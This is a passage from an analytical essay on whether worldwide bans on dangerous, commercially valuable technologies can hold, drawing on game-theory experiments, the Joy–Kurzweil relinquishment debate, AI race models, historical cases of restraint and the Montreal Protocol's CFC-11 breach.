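Weber found that large groups could succeed if they started small. He began with pairs and added newcomers, who had seen the group's record, until each group had 12 players. Several of these groups kept their lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group kept it above 1 if it began with 12 players or if its newcomers had not seen the record. This suggests that a ban is more likely to hold if it begins while only a few actors could break it, and if later ones can see that the first have kept to it.

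Governments negotiating a ban can talk to each other far more than most of these players could. They also have more at stake, which should make restraint easier. But governments could not try again after a breach that destroyed the biosphere, as a player could after losing trust in one round.

### A catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups that could prevent a catastrophe only if their combined effort was large enough. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to every member. Unless the group bought 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

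A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine bought theirs, a student who bought nothing would save €6 but trigger the catastrophe and lose more than €15, so free riding was pointless. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe. It made no significant difference whether the loss was fixed at €15 or could be anything from €10 to €20. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Those two were only 1% of the 200 students, but because each group had ten members, they caused 10% of the groups to fail.

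In the other two versions, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips. These groups proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80 on average. All 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, and 16 had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

Within the uncertain range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, far less than the €1 price of the later chips. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

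If this explanation is right, cooperation should return once the range narrows to about 16 chips, where contributing a chip pays for itself. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), reports that no group avoided the catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone and colleagues also ran a ten-round game in which some groups unexpectedly learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a much narrower range. Cooperation improved, but not reliably enough to prevent the catastrophe.

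This is discouraging for technologies that become dangerous at some unknown level of ability. Actors can all agree that the worst outcome would be terrible and still disagree about how close they are to it. Each further step looks unlikely to be the one that causes it, and whoever takes that step keeps the profit.

### What commercial value adds

In the calculations so far, the cost of abstaining is fixed, but in a market it depends on what competitors do. Suppose the total profit from a technology is 20. If all 20 actors sell it, each earns 1. If 19 abstain, the last one can earn the whole 20, so the temptation to defect is greatest when the ban has almost succeeded. Suppose also that the ban is worth 5 to each actor if it holds and nothing if anyone breaks it. Without the profit, this would be a weakest-link game, and no actor that trusted the others would have a reason to defect. With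 the profit, a sole defector gives up 5 and gains 20, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

A cheat would earn less than the example suggests, because a company openly selling a banned product would soon be caught. Cheating is a greater danger where the product can be used in secret, for instance to trade on financial markets or speed up other research, or where countries outside the ban will buy it.

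A government may also refuse a ban that would benefit its country because the firms that would lose from it lobby harder than the citizens who would gain. Suppose a ban would cost five firms $2 billion each and benefit 100 million citizens by $200 each. Together, the citizens would gain twice what the firms lost. But each firm has $2 billion at stake and can afford lawyers, advertisements and a permanent office near the legislature, while few citizens will even write a letter for $200. Citizens can also free-ride, since each would benefit from the ban whether or not they had campaigned for it. The same lobbying can weaken enforcement after the government has signed.

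### Holdouts

In the weakest-link game, any actor can ruin the ban, so any actor can demand payment not to. Bostrom warned of this kind of bargaining in 2002, and it can fail. Suppose a ban would create 100 units of gain and 17 of the 20 actors have joined. Each of the three holdouts can truthfully say that the whole gain will be lost if it refuses. If each demands 40 units, the demands add up to 120 and there is no deal, even though 100 units were enough to make everyone better off.

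Actors can also gain by waiting, because the last one to join can ask for more than the earlier ones could once the group needs only its signature. If everyone would rather be last, the negotiations may drag on while the technology advances. Holdouts have much less power in the free-rider game, since 19 abstainers out of 20 would secure 95 of the 100 units.

It is hard to check whether a holdout is overstating the payment it needs. A country that would accept a payment of 5 can claim that its industry would lose 30. Payments may also create new holdouts, because a country without a research programme could start one in order to be paid to give it up. Payments meant to stop development could therefore increase the number of actors capable of it.

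### Hidden cheating and dual-use work

An actor may also sign a ban and break it in secret. Let G be what the actor gains if nobody finds out, and d the chance that somebody does. If a cheat who is caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty, cheating is unprofitable only when the penalty is larger than

G × (1 − d) / d

To deter cheating, a penalty must exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, nine times the gain if it is 10%, and 99 times the gain if it is 1%. No authority above countries could impose such penalties. As the FAO paper points out, the International Court of Justice can't make an accused country defend itself or accept a punishment.

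As Joy argued, cheating is hardest to detect when it resembles legitimate work. Legitimate work can also turn into the forbidden kind, as in Bostrom's example of nuclear power. Engineers could in principle build only peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but it may be very hard in practice to keep the same technology out of weapons. A researcher may also cross the line by accident. Australian scientists who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work in the open literature. A ban on biological weapons would not have caught them, since they were working on pest control.

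Dual-use work also leads to false alarms. Suppose one laboratory in 100 is cheating, and an inspection flags 90% of cheats but also 5% of honest laboratories. Inspecting 100 laboratories would then flag about one cheat and five honest ones. In a weakest-link game, a false alarm can be nearly as damaging as real cheating, because an actor that needs 98.8% confidence in each of the others may give up on the ban after a single unresolved suspicion.

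### What if the technology would kill its builder?

One reply is that some technologies would leave no temptation to cheat. If a device is certain to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, nobody can profit from building it. Every sane actor would prefer that nobody build it, and would refrain whatever the others did.

If the danger is certain and everyone knows it, no one has a reason to refuse or cheat, except for the suicidal regimes and terrorists Bostrom describes. A government that wants the device as a threat might also refuse or cheat, since Bostrom notes that making one's own weapons deliberately risky can be an advantage in a confrontation.

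In most cases, though, the danger is only probable. Let r be an actor's own estimate of the chance of disaster, G its gain if all goes well and L its loss if it does not. Going ahead looks worthwhile if

r < G / (G + L)

If the loss, L, is nine times the gain, an actor goes ahead when it estimates the risk at below 10%. If 19 actors estimate the risk at 30% and one estimates it at 5%, that one builds the technology. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that here the optimist is also risking its own life. L includes only the actor's private loss, so a ruler who cares about nobody else counts one death, not eight billion, and accepts a much higher risk than humanity should.

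The problem is therefore now disagreement about the danger rather than the temptation of an obvious profit. Supporters of a ban must persuade even the most optimistic actor capable of developing the technology, and the evidence that would settle the argument may not appear until the disaster happens.

People have gone ahead in such circumstances before. They tested the first atomic bomb despite some concern that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists now know that such a reaction was physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that, given what people knew at the time, there was still a risk in the sense that matters for a decision.

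His own 2002 article lists badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct, but still recommends developing superintelligence early. It argues that humanity would have to face the dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help reduce other risks, such as those of nanotechnology. Someone who accepted that argument could take the danger seriously and still break a ban to make everyone safer.

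### Racing towards a danger that everyone accepts

Actors may take large risks even if they agree about the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how with a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

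A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be as careful as it likes until those two values are equal, which happens at

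s = Δ / e

or at full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%, and at 0.2 it disappears.

More teams usually mean a closer race. If abilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 95% with 20. These figures come from a deliberately extreme case. The model also gives teams no option to stay out of the race and assumes they know exactly how much risk they are taking. Even so, the teams take these risks although they all understand that a disaster would destroy the winner too.

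Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, and 67% if both teams know both abilities. When the race is close, a leader that knows this drops nearly all its safety precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands keeps some. This is a problem for any ban that relies on inspections, because inspectors who reassure each side that the other is complying may also reveal how close the other is to being able to build the technology.

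## Will a commercially valuable technology be built sooner or later anyway?

Some critics of bans argue that the details of incentives hardly matter in the long run, because somebody will eventually build any technology worth having. If they are right, a ban can only delay it. Much of this argument goes back to 2000, when Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up parts of three promising fields.

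### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, such as engineered germs and nanobots, could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He feared that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release a plague, that tiny replicators might crowd out living things, and that robots might displace humans. Creating these dangers would take only knowledge, unlike building nuclear weapons, so small groups and even individuals could do it.

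Joy didn't list the research that should stop. He thought people could work out what to give up once they agreed on where humanity was heading. It was unclear whether he meant all of nanotechnology, which many industries were pursuing, or only devices able to reproduce in the wild, which nobody was selling. His critics mostly attacked the idea of giving up the whole field.

He proposed checking that people had stopped through inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering online work as well as laboratories. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would have to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He saw this as answering a call by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

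Such a pledge works better against large projects than small ones. If each person on a secret project has a 10% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, a team of 20 has an 88% chance of being exposed, while a team of three has only a 27% chance. Joy was most worried about technologies that a few people could develop, and whistleblowing helps least against those.

His main precedents were the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that countries had not given up nuclear weapons. After the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb, helped write a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency. A version reached the United Nations in June 1946, but governments never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. All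 these precedents concern weapons, not products that companies wanted to sell.

### The replies to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, shared his fears but rejected the remedy. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it was the result of a long trend towards smaller components, which many groups were pursuing for different reasons, rather than a single project. He argued that giving up such a field would deprive sick people of treatments and would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried it. The work would also continue underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

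Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed that engineers give up only devices able to reproduce in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle designed another safeguard, in which replicators don't carry the instructions for copying themselves. Each would have to fetch them from a secure central server, so a stray device could not multiply. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions.

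A narrow ban is easier to keep because it leaves most of the profit intact. In the earlier weakest-link example, reducing what an actor gave up by abstaining from four fifths of a perfect ban's value to one fifth lowered the confidence it needed that each other actor would abstain from 98.8% to 92%. But a narrow ban doesn't make a breach any less harmful, and it won't deter someone who wants the forbidden device as a weapon.

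Kurzweil relied on defences against that danger. He pointed to computer viruses, which did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks because people had developed protection against them. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill, but expected deadlier replicators to provoke a much stronger response. One weakness of the comparison is that programmers improved their defences by suffering repeated attacks, which nobody could do after a replicator had destroyed the biosphere.

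The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), putting the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero". Countries had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from pursuing technologies with huge benefits. He also thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because the responsible would disarm while others kept working. In terms of the penalty, More was claiming that q is almost zero and that L, the value left after a breach, is negative. He wanted open societies to move faster and build defences.

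More's argument about disarmament is strongest when the danger is deliberate misuse and the leading developers can build a defence. It is much weaker when even careful developers could cause a disaster by accident, because each additional responsible laboratory then adds to the risk.

He also argued on moral grounds that delay would mean more deaths every day, because billions of people suffer from illness and he believed these technologies could cure much of it. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of an infinite loss makes belief in God look like the best bet. More agreed that relinquishment would be the right choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm, but he denied that it would reduce the risk or that the harm would be small.

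The legal scholar John McGinnis later applied the disarmament argument to AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he judged that neither relinquishing AI nor regulating its dangerous kinds was feasible. AI is so central to modern military power, he argued, that holding it back would "empower the worst nations on earth". He preferred government support for friendly AI, so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds. His argument depends on how well countries can verify a ban. If each could see that its rivals had stopped, all could stop without any falling behind, but otherwise the countries that keep their promises lose ground to those that don't.

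John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the idea that a technology can be unstoppable. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until about a year before Brown and Duguid wrote. Since then, the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers had begun boycotting modified food.

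Brown and Duguid added that a warning can prevent what it predicts. They thought that Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society, both helped avert those futures by warning of them. Brown and Duguid were less successful at forecasting AI, since they thought computers were about as far as ever from the common sense and language skills of a five-year-old.

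Their examples show that people can slow or redirect a profitable technology, but not that they can prevent its use everywhere. Joy's own article reported that more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other organisms. If one user is enough to cause a catastrophe, slower adoption only postpones the danger.

### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states the idea that technologies arrive eventually as the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

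He argues that choices about research funding affect when a capability arrives more than whether it does. If people neglect the direct route to a capability, they may reach it indirectly. Otherwise, better instruments and a deeper understanding in other fields will eventually make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. A ban on one field therefore becomes harder to maintain while the rest of science continues, because people need fewer and fewer resources to break it.

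The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* overstates the conjecture by describing it as covering every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's conjecture covers only important basic capabilities. He also offers a weaker version, in which people obtain most of these, so any particular banned technology could be an exception.

Even the full conjecture doesn't prove that a given ban must fail. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though science continued. A ban that lasted forever would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that such a ban is impossible is assuming what they need to prove.

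The conjecture also has no timetable, so it could be true even if a ban delayed a capability for a thousand years, which would be ample time to develop a defence. Bostrom notes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and a temporary ban can change that order.

Obtaining a capability is also different from using it, as Bostrom points out. People know how to do many things that they choose not to do. This distinction offers little reassurance when the first working example of a technology could escape and multiply.

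The conjecture is about capabilities, but a ban usually covers a particular technology. Engineers can reach the same capability by different methods, so a country may give up a dangerous method and still get most of the benefit from a safer one. For the same reason, a ban meant to prevent the capability itself can fail if it outlaws only one method.

### How competition selects technologies

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify who would make the effort or why. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that become richer or stronger tend to expand, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while those that fall behind come under pressure to change. Over time, competition pushes the survivors towards whatever makes a society powerful, whether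 or not anyone likes the result.

Bostrom makes a similar observation about the past in his shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He suggests that a world with a single highest authority would not face this pressure, because it would have no outside competitor.

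The larger the advantage a technology gives, the sooner a country that gives it up will fall behind. Suppose two equally rich countries both grow by 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. After about 70 years, it will be twice as rich as the other. If the technology raised its growth to 7%, this would take about 15 years. A country could give up the first technology for a generation without much danger, but giving up the second would soon change the balance of power.

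Dafoe argued that this kind of determinism can be true on a large scale while social choices still matter on a smaller one. People in one country may reject a technology for decades even if the world moves towards it. His mechanism also favours only technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. A technology can be very valuable to humanity without giving its owner an advantage over rivals, and competition then does little to spread it. The cases in which people have held back from a technology fit this pattern fairly well.

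### Technologies that people have held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. By 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, one of the group's researchers, had studied three such cases in detail. The table gives the estimates for them from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, along with three cases from biology without comparable estimates. None of the six cases depends on a binding worldwide treaty.

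| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Start of the restraint | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 or 2006 | Growing research since 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Other countries kept building |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 | At least 60 trials from 1970 to 2018 |
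| Cloning a human baby | Unknown, probably small | 1997 | None confirmed |
| Heritable genome editing | Unknown, probably small so far | 2015 | He Jiankui's experiment in 2018 |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Unknown, probably small so far | 2024 | None known |

In the first case, cooling the planet with particles, countries have not yet faced the conditions under which restraint would be hardest. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives an estimated cost of only $1–10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the benefit, and a large country could afford that alone. But most of the benefit lies in the future. The particles would work within months or years, and warming does not yet do very much damage, so a country loses little by waiting.

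Scientists and campaigners have done more to hold back research than governments have. Opponents of experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition is partly why the evidence is lacking. The taboo on such research also depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

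Restraint on nuclear power was clearly a choice, since the technology worked and some countries relied on it. Companies and consumers could also have gained directly from using it. AI Impacts estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned nuclear power, and American regulations made plants about ten times as expensive to build. But France kept building plants, so the restraint came from national decisions that other countries did not have to adopt.

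Nuclear power also shows how restraint can make a technology less attractive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity lowered the cost of building plants. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power became less competitive. If a ban has the same effect, the yearly risk of a breach may fall over time, as in the table where it fell by a tenth each year. This works best when nearly everyone holds back, because a few enthusiastic builders could keep lowering the cost for everyone else.

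The vaccine case involved huge losses, but not for the companies that held back. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Pfizer and Moderna would have gained little from this, since demand for their vaccines would have been much the same a month or two later, and a company that defied medical ethics might have lost its standing altogether. The ethics boards that approve trials had even less reason to hurry, because people blame a board if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for patients who died waiting for a vaccine.

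In the cases AI Impacts studied, society may have forgone trillions of dollars, but the amount any one actor could have kept may have been closer to $10 billion. AI Impacts considers this gap the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For a profitable technology, the amount one actor could keep is a better guide to whether someone will break a ban.

#### Cloning and heritable editing

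Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments then outlawed cloning human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a child.

Money probably tempted few people to try cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so the first human clones would have involved many failed pregnancies and a high risk of serious defects. Most people who want children have other ways to have them, and a doctor who offered cloning would risk prison in many countries. Companies developed the technique where it was legal and profitable, and they clone dogs and horses for paying customers, but they refrained from the one use that most people found repugnant.

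Thirty years without a confirmed breach is good evidence only against a high annual risk. If the chance of a breach had been 10% a year, the chance of going thirty years without one would have been only 4%. At 1% a year, it would have been 74%. A breach may also have gone undetected, since a secret clone might look like any other child.

The norm against heritable genome editing is newer than the one against cloning and has held less well. He Jiankui broke it within three years of the 2015 summit statement, and a Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019. No other team is known to have followed him. As with cloning, the immediate market is limited, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use an unaffected one. The temptation to break the norm would be much greater if editing became safe enough to give children traits their parents wanted.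 Neither norm has yet been tested by a large market that appears legal.

#### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror-image bacteria more closely match the dangers Joy had in mind. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things generally use only one form of each of their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so after a single escape it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

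In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror life and called on researchers not to create it. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, the international scientific community has since taken up the issue. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees that making mirror life is "a very, very bad idea", then explains that preventing it is harder than one might think.

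Agreement has not yet become a settled rule. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) described scientists who were still pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) reports that mirror life does not exist, that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, and that policy discussions are still emerging.

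The scientists are holding back for the right kind of reason, but so far they have given up little. Most of the expected value is in mirror molecules, which could become new medicines, and chemists can make some of them without building an organism. A ban on the organisms alone would be what Kurzweil calls fine-grained relinquishment. The line is hard to draw, since tools that make mirror molecules cheaper to produce could also bring a mirror cell closer.

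Two years of restraint is also almost no evidence of whether the rule will last, because nobody can currently break it. In the weakest-link experiments, for example, players who had coordinated perfectly when it cost nothing stopped doing so once it had a cost. But the scientists have started while nobody has the capability, which is when Weber's results suggest a norm is most likely to take hold.

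### A longer list of abandoned projects

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered a much larger and looser set of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes some of them and argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they overlook this history.

Many of his examples involve weapons. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no one built it. These cases count against a simple version of Dafoe's mechanism, because they show that governments sometimes pass up weapons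 their rivals might build.

Maas acknowledges, however, that the motives were mixed. Some projects looked too expensive or unlikely to work. Others ended because of political instability or fights between departments. Only in a few cases did decision-makers seem to hold back because of the risks to others, a treaty, public pressure or their country's standing. Giving up a bomb that is too big to be useful is weak evidence that people would give up something they badly wanted.

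Several of the older examples are delays that ended. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. They lost it partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, and they are now selling in large numbers again. Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Japan faced little foreign military competition for most of that time, and it rearmed quickly after Western warships arrived in the 1850s. These cases fit Bostrom's conjecture well, since the technologies eventually arrived or returned, but they also show that the delay can last for centuries.

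According to Maas, restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain path to completion, had nothing to sell along the way, was run by a single institution, or faced a hostile public. A single institution can end a project that it alone controls, but a commercially valuable technology usually has many owners, and revenue from each improvement helps fund the next. Maas thinks that AI lacks most of the features that favor restraint or has them only weakly, and he presents restraint as a backup strategy rather than a reliable plan.

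AI Impacts adds that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of nuclear power grow with the number of plants. If so, norms and regulations as successful as those that held back nuclear power would not be enough for AI, because they did not stop every country from building plants.

### Why the record is hard to read

Maas argues that historians and the public remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control, while projects that nobody built end up in footnotes. Some left no public record. People who do learn of an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked, and so not count it as restraint. As a result, restraint looks rarer than it was, and the technologies that succeeded look more inevitable than they were.

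Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. AI Impacts found its cases by searching for examples of restraint, partly through brainstorming and asking other people. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, and the success rate depends on that number. If all of Maas's 160 candidates were real successes, the rate would be 80% out of 200 total attempts, but only 5% out of 3,200.

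Researchers can also conclude that a valuable technology was given up when it would have earned its developers little. They tend to measure the possible benefit to society, which can be far more than anyone would have been paid. Secret violations also make restraint look more common than it is, since a hidden programme looks like compliance until someone exposes it. The Soviet Union, for example, continued to develop biological weapons after promising to stop.

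The length of the record is also a problem, because any restraint that still holds could end later. A list of such cases drawn up in 2005 could have included research on cooling the planet, and one from 2017 could have included heritable human gene editing, with no exceptions. Both entries would have needed correcting within about a year.

Counting unbuilt projects more fairly would raise the estimated chance that people will hold back from a technology in general. It would have much less effect on the estimated chance that a permanent ban will succeed when the technology is profitable and a single defector could cause a catastrophe with it. Where people gave up the most value, either those who held back could not have kept most of it or other countries went ahead. In the cases where almost nobody went ahead, there was little money to be made or the technology did not yet work. In none of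 these cases did many capable actors all hold back from a large private profit over a long period.

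## What happened when governments tried to ban a technology worldwide?

None of those cases depended on a binding worldwide treaty, but governments have tried several times to agree on one. Five attempts had very different results: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the landmine treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international ownership. Whaling is an old industry rather than a new technology, but the countries that wanted to end it also faced a few that wanted to continue.

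| Target of the ban | What countries would give up | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Harm one defector could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals (1987) | Modest profits | Good | Easy to notice in the air, slower to trace | A small delay in the ozone layer's recovery | Nearly complete phase-out, with one large breach that has mostly ended |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | Profits of a shrinking industry | Good | Fairly easy | Fewer whales in some areas | Much smaller catches, but three countries continued |
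| Antipersonnel mines (1997) | A cheap aid to defence | Partial | Easy after use, hard for hidden stocks | Deaths and injuries where it lays the mines | 162 members, after five withdrawals |
| National control of dangerous atomic work (1946) | A decisive weapon | None | Hard by inspection alone | Destruction of cities | Never adopted |
| Biological weapons (1972) | A weapon of uncertain value | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Very hard | Possibly a pandemic | Nearly universal membership, but a huge secret Soviet programme |

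### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap, stable and safe to handle. Because they are so stable, CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

The first version of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) was fairly weak. Industrialised countries agreed to hold their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. But the treaty let a large majority of members speed up the schedule for chemicals it already covered, and the new dates would bind even countries that voted against them. In 1990 the members agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, though developing countries had until 2010. Members later added other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons,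 which replaced CFCs in many uses and don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate.

Substitutes made the cuts in CFCs affordable. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. In terms of the earlier games, the cost of abstaining was low and falling.

The negotiators also discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty, with trade rules that would deprive them of suppliers and customers. *Article 4*, published by the UN environment agency (UNEP), required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members at the start of 1990. An earlier wording, also published by UNEP, barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the chemicals to non-members starting in 1993, and provided for a ban on importing products that contained them.

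Poorer countries had a reasonable complaint about the Montreal Protocol, since rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and owned most of the patents on the replacement chemicals. China and India stayed out in 1987. The members created a fund, which has spent billions of dollars helping developing countries switch to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Paying holdouts worked partly because the fund covered only the extra cost of switching, which outsiders could check factory by factory. The two countries also couldn't have kept the treaty from taking effect, because it needed only 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

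Every country had joined the treaty, but compliance was not universal. Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment and kept falling. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed that after 2012 the concentration in the air fell only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

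Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air carrying industrial pollutants from eastern Asia had also begun to carry extra CFC-11. Demolishing old buildings could not plausibly have released so much, so Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making the chemical and not reporting it.

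Scientists using monitoring stations closer to the source later traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, and nobody has fully explained the rest. China inspected factories and tightened enforcement, although its inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the breach.

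Because most of it stays in the foam for years, the producers probably made much more CFC-11 than had escaped by then, perhaps 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Even so, the effect on the ozone layer should be small. The extra emissions were about 4% of the late-1980s peak of 350,000 tonnes a year. If the illegal production has stopped for good, the chlorine it adds in future should be less than 2.5% of the amount from other gases.

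The outcome resembles that of the hypothetical ozone ban described earlier, in which cheating was likely but did little harm. Scientists took about five years to discover and publish the breach, and emissions took another year to fall. That was fast enough for a chemical that does damage gradually, but would have been far too slow for a self-replicating device.

### Commercial whaling

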